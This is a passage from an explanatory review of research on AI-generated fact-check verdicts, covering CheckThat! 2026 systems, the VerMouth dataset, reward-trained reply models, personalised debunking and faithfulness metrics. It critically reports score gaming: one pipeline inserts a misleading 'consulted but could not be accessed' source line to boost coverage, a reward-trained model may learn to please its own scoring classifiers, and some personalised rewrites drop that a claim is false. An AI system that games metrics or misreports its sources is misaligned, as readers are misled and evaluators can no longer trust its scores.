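| Fine-tuning | 0.387 | 0.336 |

Translation lowered every score, but a fine-tuned model with a translated article still did better than an untuned one with the original. Chain of thought did worst. Russo and colleagues found that the model sometimes accumulated errors from step to step, chose arguments that differed from the professional's, or answered in the wrong language.

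Professional fact-checkers who rated the verdicts from 1 to 5 agreed with this order. They gave the highest marks to the model fine-tuned on original articles with English instructions, whereas the evaluators in *Face the Facts!* tended to prefer untuned models. This may be because the EuroVerdict raters could see the professional verdict, and one of their three questions was how similar the model's verdict was to it. Another possible reason is that EuroVerdict's training verdicts were written with less reliance on an accompanying article.

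With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model also had to label each claim, and it labelled 237 of the 245 test claims "false" when it had the original articles. Russo and colleagues count this as more than 95% correct. However, the dataset contains no claims that fact-checkers had rated true, so labelling every claim "false" would have scored 100%. A model fine-tuned on this dataset alone gets no examples of verdicts that confirm a claim.

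### Whole articles, with the conclusion supplied

By 2026, researchers were trying to generate the fact-check article itself. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) proposed this task because professionals publish their findings in that form. CheckThat!, a recurring competition for fact-checking software, adopted it the same year. Each system receives a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they consulted (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). The system has to write an article with citations, but does not have to find the evidence or judge the claim.

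CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3*, the organisers' page, gives the example of a claim that the Indian website OpIndia had reported Greta Thunberg's real name as Ghazala Bhat. The example includes the rating "false" and the URLs of three Twitter posts and a Facebook search.

The organisers ranked systems by the average of four scores. Entailment measures how far the generated article and the professional one support each other, as scored by a model trained to detect when one text follows from another. Citation recall is the share of cited sentences that are supported by their sources, and citation precision also requires every cited source to be necessary. Coverage is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites.

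*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes a system that takes the supplied verdict as its starting point, which its developers call verdict anchoring. It works in four steps:

1. The program sets aside documents that are empty or bear little resemblance to the claim.
2. It groups the remaining documents by topic and picks the sentences closest to the claim, with at least one from each document.
3. Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters, receives the claim, the verdict and these sentences, and writes an article towards that verdict.
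4. Another program repairs the citations and adds any that are missing.

In a trial on 200 claims, replacing a plain prompt with the verdict-anchored one, which gives the model the correct verdict, raised the average score from 0.313 to 0.430. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210, and the developers suggest that a model that already has its conclusion can concentrate on citing its sources. Entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311, so knowing the verdict evidently did little to help the model reproduce the professionals' reasoning.

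*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) reproduces the official results for all eleven teams. The table shows the top three, another team called SourceMinds, and the organisers' baseline, which only prompted OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

| Team | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
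| UTS | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| SourceMinds | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

DS@GT beat the baseline by 0.156, and coverage accounts for 0.143 of that. Some of the coverage comes from a sentence the program adds automatically, which lists the documents set aside in the first step as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Some of these documents did contain text but did not resemble the claim closely enough. The model that wrote the article never saw any of them. The developers say they added the sentence to improve the score, but a reader of the article could not know that.

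The UTS system came second without using a language model to write the article. Its program fills in a template with an opening sentence, one sentence from each source beginning "According to" and the website's name, and a conclusion. It uses a small language model, the same one the organisers used to score citations, only to check whether each source supports the sentence taken from it. When Galat and Rizoiu had larger models write the articles, the scores fell. They acknowledge that their template does not produce the fluent prose that fact-checking needs, so a high score in this competition is weak evidence of a good article.

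According to Struß and colleagues, earlier evaluations found that model-written articles were considerably worse than expert-written ones, especially at arguing from the evidence to the verdict. All three teams that describe their systems here used small or medium-sized open models, so their results show little about what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### When the supplied conclusion is wrong

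None of the four scores would reveal a mistake in the supplied verdict. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, allow for such a mistake by treating the verdict as a strong starting assumption that the evidence may contradict. They instruct the model in one prompt to note any conflict while it plans the article, and in another to explain the conflict to readers and not to "rationalize the stated verdict".

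This is a sensible precaution, but Hasan and colleagues did not test it by supplying wrong verdicts. The competition's scoring would also discourage it, because an article that correctly disputed a fact-checker's mistake would probably lose points for entailment. The professional article it has to match contains the same mistake.

Alternatively, the program can reach its own verdict. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) built a system around a small model with 4 billion parameters. The system writes search queries, summarises the web pages it finds, searches again if something is missing, and then chooses one of four labels and explains the choice. They excluded pages published after the claim to prevent the system from finding the professional fact-check.

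ClaimCheck chose the same label as the professionals for 76.4% of 500 real claims. Without any evidence, the same model scored 52.0%, below the 61.0% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". Searching helped, but the system still mislabelled nearly a quarter of the claims and gave an explanation for each wrong label. A model eight times larger did about equally well on a sample of 100 claims. Putta and colleagues warn that the system may retrieve misleading pages, especially if a search engine ranks them highly.

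A verdict written this way can only be as reliable as the collection searched and the conclusion given to the model. The prompt in *Face the Facts!* tells the model to use only the retrieved text, which discourages invention but gives a fabricated page in the collection as much weight as an official one. In the DS@GT system, changing the rating from "false" to "true" would make the same model argue for the opposite conclusion from the same documents.

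## Rewriting verdicts as emotional and social-media replies

To make VerMouth, Russo and colleagues first had ChatGPT write social-media posts from claims Full Fact had checked, and people corrected the posts. They then gave ChatGPT each post with Full Fact's verdict on the claim, and told it to rephrase the verdict "as a polite reply" to the post and to be "empathetic and apolitical".

The prompt did not include the fact-check article, so any fact in a reply that appeared in neither the verdict nor the post came from ChatGPT itself. This is probably how the government compensation programme got into the reply about vaccine liability.

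### What the editors had to fix

Two annotators corrected the replies. One was a master's student and native English speaker, the other a doctoral student fluent in English. Russo and colleagues trained them and held weekly meetings to settle doubtful cases. The annotators compared each reply with Full Fact's verdict and dealt with several recurring faults:

- ChatGPT overused phrases such as "thank you for", "I understand your concern about" and "It's important to". The annotators reworded or cut them.
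- Many replies urged the reader to do something, such as "advocate for stricter testing protocols". The annotators deleted vague appeals and toned down demanding or political ones.
- Some replies left out statistics or other details from the verdict. The annotators restored them only if the argument needed them, because extra detail can make a reply harder to read.
- Others made new assertions. The annotators had to remove any that were provably false, but could keep true ones and opinions.
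- Some replies spoke as "we" and others as "I". The annotators changed "we" to "I" unless it included the reader, as in "surely we can all agree".
- If Full Fact had found a claim wholly or partly right and the reply did not say so, the annotators could add something like "yes, you're right, but".

Keeping the replies apolitical required judging which political statements to keep or reword. The guidelines allow demands for "transparency and accountability from our government", on the grounds that most people would agree with them. For a post opposing abortion, they suggest adding "no matter what you believe" to a sentence about the number of lives affected, so that the reply sympathises without taking a side.

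The rule on new assertions does not cover a factual statement that the annotator can neither confirm nor disprove. The annotators also rarely had time to research a new fact. They got through about 150 social-media verdicts or 70 emotional ones an hour, which is 24 or 51 seconds each, enough time to compare a reply with a two-sentence verdict.

Russo and colleagues wanted each reply to read as if one person had written it, because they had in mind social correction by ordinary users. But changing "we" to "I" can make a true sentence false. Full Fact's verdicts sometimes include statements like "we have contacted them for more clarification", but an ordinary user who posts "I have contacted them" will not have done so.

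The sympathy raises a similar problem. The emotional reply about vaccine liability begins "I can't even begin to imagine the pain your loss has caused you". A person who chooses to post that sentence can mean it, but if an automated account posts it, the bereaved reader will wrongly believe that a person is offering sympathy.

### How much they changed

Russo and colleagues measured the editing with the Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate, or HTER, which comes from research on machine translation. It counts the fewest changes needed to turn the machine's text into the edited version, and divides them by the length of the edited text:

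$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{shifts}}{\text{words in the edited text}}$$

A shift moves a run of words to another place and counts as one change. In one of the guidelines' examples, the only edit to a sentence about watching for vaccine side effects changes its opening from "we must continue" to "the experts must continue". This takes one substitution and one insertion. The edited sentence has 16 words, so its HTER is 2/16, or 0.125.

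The average was 0.275 for social-media verdicts and 0.318 for emotional ones. At the average reply length, that is about 14 changes to a social-media verdict and 18 to an emotional one. Among the emotions, replies to surprised posts needed the least editing (0.262) and replies to angry posts the most (0.339). The posts themselves averaged less than 0.1 because they didn't have to be factually accurate.

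All these figures are below 0.4, the level above which editing takes about as much effort as writing from scratch. That threshold also comes from machine translation. Russo and colleagues checked the time saved only for posts, which took roughly three times as long to write from scratch as to edit, and assumed verdicts would be similar.

Most replies needed editing even with a score below 0.4. The annotators changed 91.4% of the social-media verdicts and 96.3% of the emotional ones, although the second figure covers only 2,609 of the 10,152 emotional verdicts in the dataset. Much of the editing dealt with stock phrases. A measure of repeated word sequences fell from 6.4 to 3.9 for social-media verdicts and from 6.8 to 4.2 for emotional ones.

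HTER also gives no extra weight to important changes. Adding a missing "not" to a 50-word reply scores 0.02, even if it reverses the meaning.

Professionals had less to correct in replies written by a newer model. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, asked 11 fact-checkers and 12 staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to edit 324 replies to posts that combined a misleading claim with hostility towards a group. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had written the replies from fact-checks, from NGO reports that rebut stereotypes, or from both. The experts left about 40% of the replies unchanged. Average HTER ranged from 0.128 to 0.264, depending on the type of reply and who edited it.

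Some replies were edited much more heavily than average. Fact-checkers left more than half of the replies in their own professional style unchanged, but they nearly rewrote the others, with an average HTER of 0.474. The experts spent about eight minutes on each reply, many times longer than VerMouth's annotators, partly because they also had to mark the supporting passages in the documents. The replies also still contained stock phrases, such as "it's important to recognize", which NGO staff often removed.

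### Training models on the restyled verdicts

A model trained on an edited dataset can write restyled verdicts directly from fact-check articles. Russo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the summarisation model PEGASUS, one each on neutral, social-media and emotional data, using equal amounts of each. They gave each model a claim and the article sentences most similar to it, and tested each model on all three styles.

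The table gives ROUGE-1 scores against the reference verdicts in each style.

| Method | Neutral | Social media | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentences most similar to the claim | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| PEGASUS, no training on verdicts | 0.223 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| PEGASUS, trained on neutral verdicts | 0.282 | 0.244 | 0.233 |
| PEGASUS, trained on social-media verdicts | 0.260 | 0.337 | 0.323 |
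| PEGASUS, trained on emotional verdicts | 0.246 | 0.326 | 0.337 |

The neutral model fell from 0.282 on its own style to 0.233 on emotional data, barely better than copying sentences. The two restyled models stayed near 0.33 on both social styles. (The neutral model's 0.282 is lower than the 0.355 that PEGASUS scored on Full Fact's data in the earlier benchmark, probably because this time the program chose words partly at random and did not use beam search.)

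Russo and colleagues concluded that the restyled models generalise better than the neutral model. On neutral data they trailed the neutral model by 0.022 and 0.036, whereas the neutral model trailed the best model by 0.093 and 0.104 on the two social styles.

However, the two social styles are very alike. ChatGPT wrote both sets of replies from the same verdicts with the same instruction, so testing a model trained on one set with the other is a fairly easy test. Full Fact's style is a harder test, and the restyled models scored 0.077 and 0.091 lower on it than on the style they were trained on. The neutral model scored only 0.049 lower on emotional data than on neutral data. The results show that a model needs examples of the style it is supposed to write, but they are weaker evidence that training on social-media replies makes it more adaptable.

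One example shows what each model had learned. Full Fact checked a claim that Islamic State had hacked a computer network used by universities. It found that the attack was real, but that the attribution to Islamic State seemed to come from speculation by one unnamed student.

The neutral model's verdict began "This is not the case" and quoted the network provider as saying that the attackers' identity was still under investigation. The social-media model's verdict called the breach alarming, stated that no evidence linked Islamic State to it, and expressed hope that the authorities would resolve it quickly. The emotional model's verdict stated that no official source had confirmed the news and that it was understandable to worry about education and safety.

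The restyled replies sound more like conversation, but neither names a source, and none of the three mentions the student. Both restyled replies contain "it's important to note", although VerMouth's annotators were supposed to reword or remove phrases like this. They missed some, including one in the emotional reply about vaccine liability, so the models could still learn to use them.

### Which replies people preferred

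Word overlap doesn't measure how effective people find a reply, so Russo and colleagues also ran a human evaluation. Three raters judged 180 items, 60 for each style of claim. Each item paired a claim with one verdict from each of the three fine-tuned models. The raters ranked the verdicts from 1 (most effective at countering possible misinformation in the post) to 3 (least effective), with ties allowed.

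| Training data | Neutral claims | Social-media claims | Emotional claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Social media | 1.93 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Emotional | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

Russo and colleagues wrote that for claims like those found online, social verdicts are "widely preferred" to journalistic ones, and Russo repeats the phrase in the thesis. The order of the ranks supports a preference, but "widely" is too strong. For social-media claims, the emotional model's average rank was only 0.16 better than the neutral model's, equivalent to ranking one place higher on about one item in six. The largest advantage for a restyled model was 0.25, on emotional claims.

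The strongest preference in the table is for the neutral model on neutral claims, where it led by at least 0.35. Russo and colleagues report no test of statistical significance. With so few raters and items, the differences on social-media claims could easily be due to chance.

In interviews afterwards, the raters said they disliked long-winded explanations and that too many facts and figures made a verdict seem less effective. They appreciated some empathy, which made them more tolerant of length, but reacted badly to too much empathy. This may be why the social-media model ranked slightly ahead of the emotional one even on emotional claims. Russo and colleagues read its verdicts and found that it could be mildly empathetic without overdoing it.

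The raters judged which reply ought to work, but nobody measured whether any reply changed a belief. Russo acknowledges that they answered as bystanders rather than as people who believed the claims. Testing believers would mean finding people who hold a particular false belief, and exposing participants to misinformation raises ethical problems.

Martone and colleagues also asked bystanders, but had them rate separate qualities of the edited replies. Thirty-seven people chose from five options ranging from "No attempt made" to "Very Good". The fact-checkers' guidelines called for precise, unemotional language, while the NGO guidelines called for kindness and empathy with the fears behind a hateful post. The mixed guidelines combined the two.

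| Style of reply | Challenges the facts | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages agreement | Promotes empathy for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGO | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The mixed replies scored about as well on facts as the fact-checkers' style and about as well on empathy as the NGO style. A warmer tone therefore doesn't have to make the factual correction look weaker. But the mixed replies drew on both kinds of document, so the extra material, as well as the tone, may explain their advantage. People rated the replies' empathy for the group under attack, whereas VerMouth's replies express sympathy for the person who posted the claim.

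### Training with rewards

VerMouth's editors removed faults from replies the model had already written. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, tried to train a model to write replies with the desired qualities. They began with the replies that people write. Earlier research had found that ordinary users write 96% of the replies that counter misinformation on Twitter, and that two in three of these are rude and lack evidence.

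He and colleagues collected 754 such replies to tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. The tweets claimed that the vaccines contained microchips, altered DNA or caused infertility, or repeated conspiracy theories about Bill Gates. 288 of the replies were rude, only 51 were polite, and only 181 offered evidence. Because so few were good examples, the researchers also had 17 students write replies according to guidelines, and kept 591 of the students' replies.

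Their system, MisinfoCorrect, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, other programs score it, and training makes replies like it more likely in proportion to the score. The score, called the reward, is a weighted sum of five parts:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{polite}}+\beta\,r_{\text{refute}}+\gamma\,r_{\text{evidence}}+\theta\,r_{\text{fluent}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{relevant}}$$

The Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts. Three classifiers, which are models trained to sort texts into categories, judge whether the reply is polite, whether it rejects the claim and whether it gives supporting reasons. A language model rates its fluency, and the similarity between its vector and the post's serves as a measure of relevance. For a post *m* and a reply *c*, the training loss is:

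$$L=-r\,\log P(c\mid m)$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, minimising the loss makes the model more likely to produce a professional's verdict. Here, *c* is the model's own reply, and the higher its reward, the more training raises the probability of similar replies.

He and colleagues tested the rewards separately to see what each contributed. The table gives the classifiers' scores.

| Rewards used | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence |
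|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 |
| Politeness only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 |
| Refutation only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 |
| Evidence only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| All five | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 |

Rewarding politeness alone made the model's replies less likely to refute the claim, and rewarding refutation alone made them ruder. Using all five rewards gave a compromise. However, the same classifiers supplied the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning to write text that those classifiers score highly.

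Human judges saw less difference. Ten people compared pairs of replies, with two people judging each pair, and He and colleagues counted only the pairs on which both agreed. MisinfoCorrect's reply beat the real Twitter reply in 76% of 46 pairs, but many of the Twitter replies were rude and so easy to beat. The comparison with DialoGPT, a similar model trained on the same replies without rewards, is more informative. The judges preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 of 41 pairs and DialoGPT in 11, and rated the other 15 equal.

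The choice of training examples seems to have mattered at least as much as the rewards. MisinfoCorrect's refutation score fell from 0.931 to 0.797 when He and colleagues left out the students' replies, and to 0.831 when they kept the replies but removed the rewards.

MisinfoCorrect has no fact-check to write from, and none of its five rewards compares a reply with a source. The evidence classifier learned to recognise replies that offer supporting statements, so an invented statement could earn the same reward as a true one. One sample reply says that the vaccine is not gene therapy, has nothing to do with DNA and only uses mRNA, then ends "Please stop this misinformation", without giving the reader any way to check these claims. Russo also objects that the model relies on what it learned in training and would need retraining as new false claims appear.

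Later systems add a source of facts. *Evidence-Driven Retrieval Augmented Response Generation for Online Misinformation* (2024) describes a system that searches for scientific evidence relevant to the claim, then uses it to write a reply. The system is still trained with reinforcement learning, partly to make its replies polite and to refute the claim. Xu, Zhang and Deng's system, MisMitiFact, also grounds its replies in facts. It uses simple critiques as feedback, which is more efficient than having a large model repeatedly check its own work.

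### Adapting a correction to its reader

VerMouth's replies respond to the emotion in a post but are not written for any particular reader. Newer systems try to account for who will read the correction. *Ask or Answer* (2026) covers multi-turn conversations about health misinformation. It rates a correction from 1 to 5, partly on how well the framing suits the user's stance, health literacy and commitment to the belief. A correction that points in the right direction but suits the user poorly can score no more than 3.2 for framing.

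In *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) tailored verdicts to 32 personality profiles. The profiles cover every combination of high and low levels of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote Full Fact's verdicts on 933 false claims for each profile, with instructions to change the tone and emphasis but not the facts.

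Three language models, one of them Qwen3-32B itself, played people with each personality and rated how persuasive the verdicts were. No human readers took part. On average, the models gave the highest ratings to verdicts written for the profile they were playing, then to verdicts written for other profiles, and the lowest to Full Fact's originals.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to prefer text written by AI, but say this does not affect their results because a model wrote all the personalised verdicts. That holds for comparisons between personalised verdicts, but Full Fact's staff wrote the originals, so the bias could explain at least part of the originals' low ratings. The gap between matched and mismatched verdicts is better evidence of personalisation, though judges based on Llama 3 sometimes preferred a mismatched verdict.

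The rewriting also changed some of the content. One claim was that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had said he didn't need the vaccine because he was healthy. Full Fact began its verdict by calling this a misquote, and explained that Bourla had not wanted to take the vaccine ahead of more vulnerable people and had since received two doses.

The version for an introverted, agreeable reader omits that Bourla was misquoted and presents his remarks as concern for people in greater need. A version for an extroverted reader also omits the misquotation, and adds that Bourla has "shown full confidence in the vaccine". These rewrites defend Bourla more warmly than the original does, but they no longer tell the reader that the claim is false.

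Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, added a check for this kind of change. Their system, PERPL, receives a claim, the evidence, a verdict, an explanation and a reader profile. The profile covers age, gender, education, news habits, interests and ways of thinking, such as whether the reader prefers careful deliberation or intuition. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite the explanation for that reader:

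1. A larger model writes four versions of each explanation. One is brief and direct, one goes through the evidence, one concentrates on the reasoning, and one uses plain language.
2. Another model checks that each version keeps the meaning of the verdict, makes only claims that the evidence supports and does not overstate them.
3. A third model plays readers with different profiles and chooses the version that suits each best.
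4. The small model learns from these choices, especially from pairs of readers who want opposite things. If one prefers version A to B and the other prefers B to A, the difference cannot simply be that one version is better written.
5. The small model then writes new versions of its own. The other models check and compare these, and it learns from the results.

In response to a claim that plants can absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit, PERPL gave a deliberative reader several paragraphs on natural absorption and the limits of the evidence. It gave an intuitive reader two sentences, the first of which was just "Refuted". Much of the difference between these replies is length, which VerMouth's raters had complained about.

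Wen and colleagues tested PERPL on 271 claims, with ten reader profiles for each. Three language models acted as judges, checking the rewrites against the evidence and comparing them with the original explanations from the reader's point of view. The table shows PERPL, the untrained version of the same small model, and two of the larger models that were given only instructions. The last column gives the share of rewrites that both passed the fidelity check and were preferred to the original, averaged over the three judges.

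| Model | Passed the fidelity check | Passed and preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| PERPL | 95.8% | 86.2% |

PERPL slightly outperformed a much larger model on the combined measure, but about 115 of its 2,710 rewrites failed the fidelity check. The simulated readers preferred Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites to the originals at least 83% of the time, yet about one in six of the model's rewrites failed the check. Developers therefore need to measure fidelity separately from reader preference.

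Training for preference can also reduce fidelity. In a separate test with one judge for each measure, the final stage of PERPL's training raised the share of rewrites that readers preferred from 82.7% to 89.8% but lowered the share that passed the fidelity check from 95.4% to 93.3%. Fidelity fell even though Wen and colleagues had filtered unfaithful rewrites out of the training examples.

The preferences come from simulated readers, whose choices depend partly on the order of the options. When Wen and colleagues showed the four versions again in a different order, only 58.9% of single choices stayed the same. They therefore kept a choice for training only if the simulated reader made it in at least three of four orders. They also plan to collect preferences from real people.

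## How verdicts go wrong, and what the scores miss

A verdict can agree fully with its evidence and still be false, because the evidence may be wrong or out of date. Most automatic scores compare a verdict with either a professional's verdict or the source, so they miss errors that don't show up in that comparison.

### Unfaithful, misled or out of date

Some verdicts misreport a reliable source. For example, the models that Russo and colleagues trained on PolitiFact's verdicts occasionally rated true statements as false. A reader could catch this mistake by opening PolitiFact's article.

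Other verdicts report a false source accurately. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 6,000 claims, some with images. One claim, about a rare purple lobster, came with a manipulated picture. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash supported the claim because of what the picture showed, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet pointed out signs of digital editing. Gemini's answer agrees with the picture, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake, and someone has to check the picture itself.

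A correct verdict can also become wrong later. Full Fact's verdict that university applications had fallen by 4% "compared to last year" doesn't say that the figures were for 2017, so someone who saw it on its own today would probably think it was about the latest applications. The model trained on PolitiFact's verdicts avoided this by mentioning the June 2017 deadline. A date matters more in a verdict meant for social media than in one that sits above a dated article.

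A model's training data also goes out of date. Yang and colleagues compared seven models on claims from before 2024 and on claims too recent for their training data. GPT-4o's score, which gives true and false claims equal weight, fell from 70.1% to 48.7%, and on a second measure it did no better than guessing on the recent claims, though it answered "unknown" for 29% of them, compared with 7.5% of the older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on both sets, but its score also fell, from 72.9% to 64.4%. Newer models are trained on later data, but they still need to search for information about anything after their own training cutoff.

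### What word overlap misses

ROUGE, the usual score for generated verdicts, counts the words a generated verdict shares with a professional's. Full Fact's verdict on vaccine liability was "Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers are immune to some, but not all, civil liability." The table compares this verdict with the false one from the earlier example and with a true one that uses different words.

| | False verdict | True verdict |
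|---|---|---|
| Text | "Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers are immune to all civil liability" | "Vaccine makers can still be sued in some cases" |
| Length | 9 words | 9 words |
| Words shared with Full Fact's 12 | 9 | 2 ("vaccine" and "some") |
| Precision | 9/9 = 1.00 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Recall | 9/12 = 0.75 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

The false verdict scores more than four times as high as the true one. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Seven of the false verdict's eight pairs also appear in Full Fact's verdict, which gives it a score of 0.74, while the true verdict shares no pairs and scores 0.

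Some measures allow for different wording. Russo and colleagues also scored their VerMouth models with METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches. It might give the true verdict credit for "makers", but that would not lower the false verdict's score. The team also used BERTScore, which compares vectors from the language model BERT. All 15 combinations of method and style scored between 0.849 and 0.896, whether the program had copied sentences or a fine-tuned model had written new ones. A measure with such a narrow range seems unlikely to penalise a missing "not" heavily.

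A program could even score well without explaining anything. Russo and colleagues point out that it could write "It is not true that" and then repeat the claim. This method would label true claims false, but it would score particularly well against PolitiFact's verdicts, which contain 71% of the claim's words on average, compared with 31% for Full Fact's.

### Checking a verdict against its source

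Faithfulness checks try to compare a verdict with its source by meaning instead of wording. One kind uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

SummaC, the measure that Russo and colleagues applied to verdicts written from search results, is a check of this kind. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. A program splits the source and the verdict into sentences.
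2. The entailment model takes each sentence of the verdict and estimates how likely each sentence of the source is to entail it.
3. The program keeps the highest estimate for each sentence of the verdict, since one supporting sentence is enough.
4. It averages these estimates over the whole verdict.

If the source has sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the verdict has sentences *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, the score is:

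$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}P(s_i\text{ entails }v_j)$$

Full Fact's article contains the sentence "However, manufacturers are not immune from all liability." This contradicts the false verdict in the table and supports the true one, so a good entailment model should reverse ROUGE's ranking of the two. But the third step can penalise a faithful sentence that draws on several parts of the source. Full Fact's own verdict combines two paragraphs, and perhaps no single sentence of the article fully entails it.

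Another kind of check uses questions and answers:

1. A program picks out a phrase in the verdict, such as "all" in "immune to all civil liability".
2. A model writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "How much civil liability are manufacturers immune to?"
3. A second model answers the question using only the source. Here it should answer "some, but not all".
4. The program compares the two answers, repeats the process for other phrases and averages the results.

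This check can show which detail is wrong, but it depends on how the program compares answers. If it counts shared words, "all" matches one of the four words in "some, but not all". The F1 score is then 0.4, even though the answers contradict each other.

Both checks start from what the verdict includes, so they can miss what it leaves out. The two misleading sentences from Full Fact's article about *The Light* would pass either check because they appear there word for word. A program can look for omissions by also writing questions from the source, but it then has to decide which of the article's facts a short verdict needs.

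Faithfulness and word overlap can move in opposite directions. When Russo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, its SummaC score rose slightly, but its word overlap with the retrieved passages fell from 0.19 to 0.10 because the untuned model had copied more of the original wording. They also found accurate verdicts that had little in common with the professional fact-checker's because the model had used a different argument from the same article.

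The checkers make mistakes as well. *Face4RAG* (2024) tested six existing set-ups on Chinese-language answers, and they judged between 68% and 79% of the synthetic examples correctly. The most accurate, RefChecker, caught every direct contradiction but only 55% of overgeneralisations and half of the errors about causes. The last two types of error matter in fact-checking. Turning "some" liability into "all" is an overgeneralisation, and *The Light* had confused deaths after a vaccination with deaths caused by it. The test's developers built a new checker that got 93% right, though they had designed it with these types of error in mind.

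Human raters can also check faithfulness. *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers* (2024) lists questions for them, including whether a summary contradicts the article, contradicts itself or adds information missing from the article. A careful rater might notice a missing qualification that software would not detect, but raters answering these questions still use the article as the standard.

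Passing a faithfulness check therefore shows that a verdict is true only if its source is true. If someone replaced Full Fact's article with a web page claiming that vaccine manufacturers have no liability at all, the false verdict would pass the entailment check and the true one would fail.

Rating explanations does not solve this either. Yang and colleagues had a language model rate them for consistency, logic and sufficient evidence. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 7.25 out of 10 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 7.01, but Gemini was more accurate about whether claims were true, scoring 68.9% against GPT-4o's 64.5%.

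### When the search finds the wrong evidence

Searching the web can make up for old training data. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool, it corrected 52.6% of its earlier mistakes. To save money, they tested the tool only on claims the model had got wrong, so they could not tell whether searching would also make some correct answers wrong.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that it can. They compared a range of systems on four datasets:

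- AVeriTeC contains political and social-media claims, with evidence from the open web.
- SciFact contains biomedical claims written by experts, with evidence from research abstracts.
- ClimateCheck contains social-media claims about the climate, with evidence from about 394,000 scientific abstracts.
- ClimateFEVER contains real-world claims about the climate, with evidence from Wikipedia.

The systems produced only labels, such as "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". But a written verdict depends on the same judgement, so a system that chooses the wrong label will probably argue for the wrong conclusion.

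The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The simple classifier learned which words in claims tend to go with each label, without using any evidence. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY came first and second in a 2025 competition that was based on AVeriTeC and limited entrants to small, openly available models.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
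| Simple classifier, claim only | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with search results | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| SANCTUARY | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

SANCTUARY labelled about 70% of claims correctly on two datasets but did little better than guessing on ClimateCheck. Search results raised Llama's accuracy on AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, made almost no difference on SciFact, and lowered it by 19 points on ClimateCheck. The simple classifier, which could not have explained its answers, did much better on ClimateCheck, but only because the wording of the claims gives clues to their labels.

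ClimateCheck is hard to search because its claims and evidence are worded very differently. One post, as paraphrased in the study, reads "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast". The post shares no words with the relevant abstract, and the search returned an unrelated document about sea temperatures. AIC CTU's first five results contained 73% of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 10% on ClimateCheck.

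Accurate evidence about something slightly different can also mislead a system. An AVeriTeC claim stated that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic Covid-19 by 90%. The search found an accurate passage about another group in the trial, where the figure was 70%. The system's answer agreed with that passage but wrongly rejected the claim.

Usmanova and colleagues then tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples from two of the datasets. The table gives the number of correct labels.

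| Evidence given to the model | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
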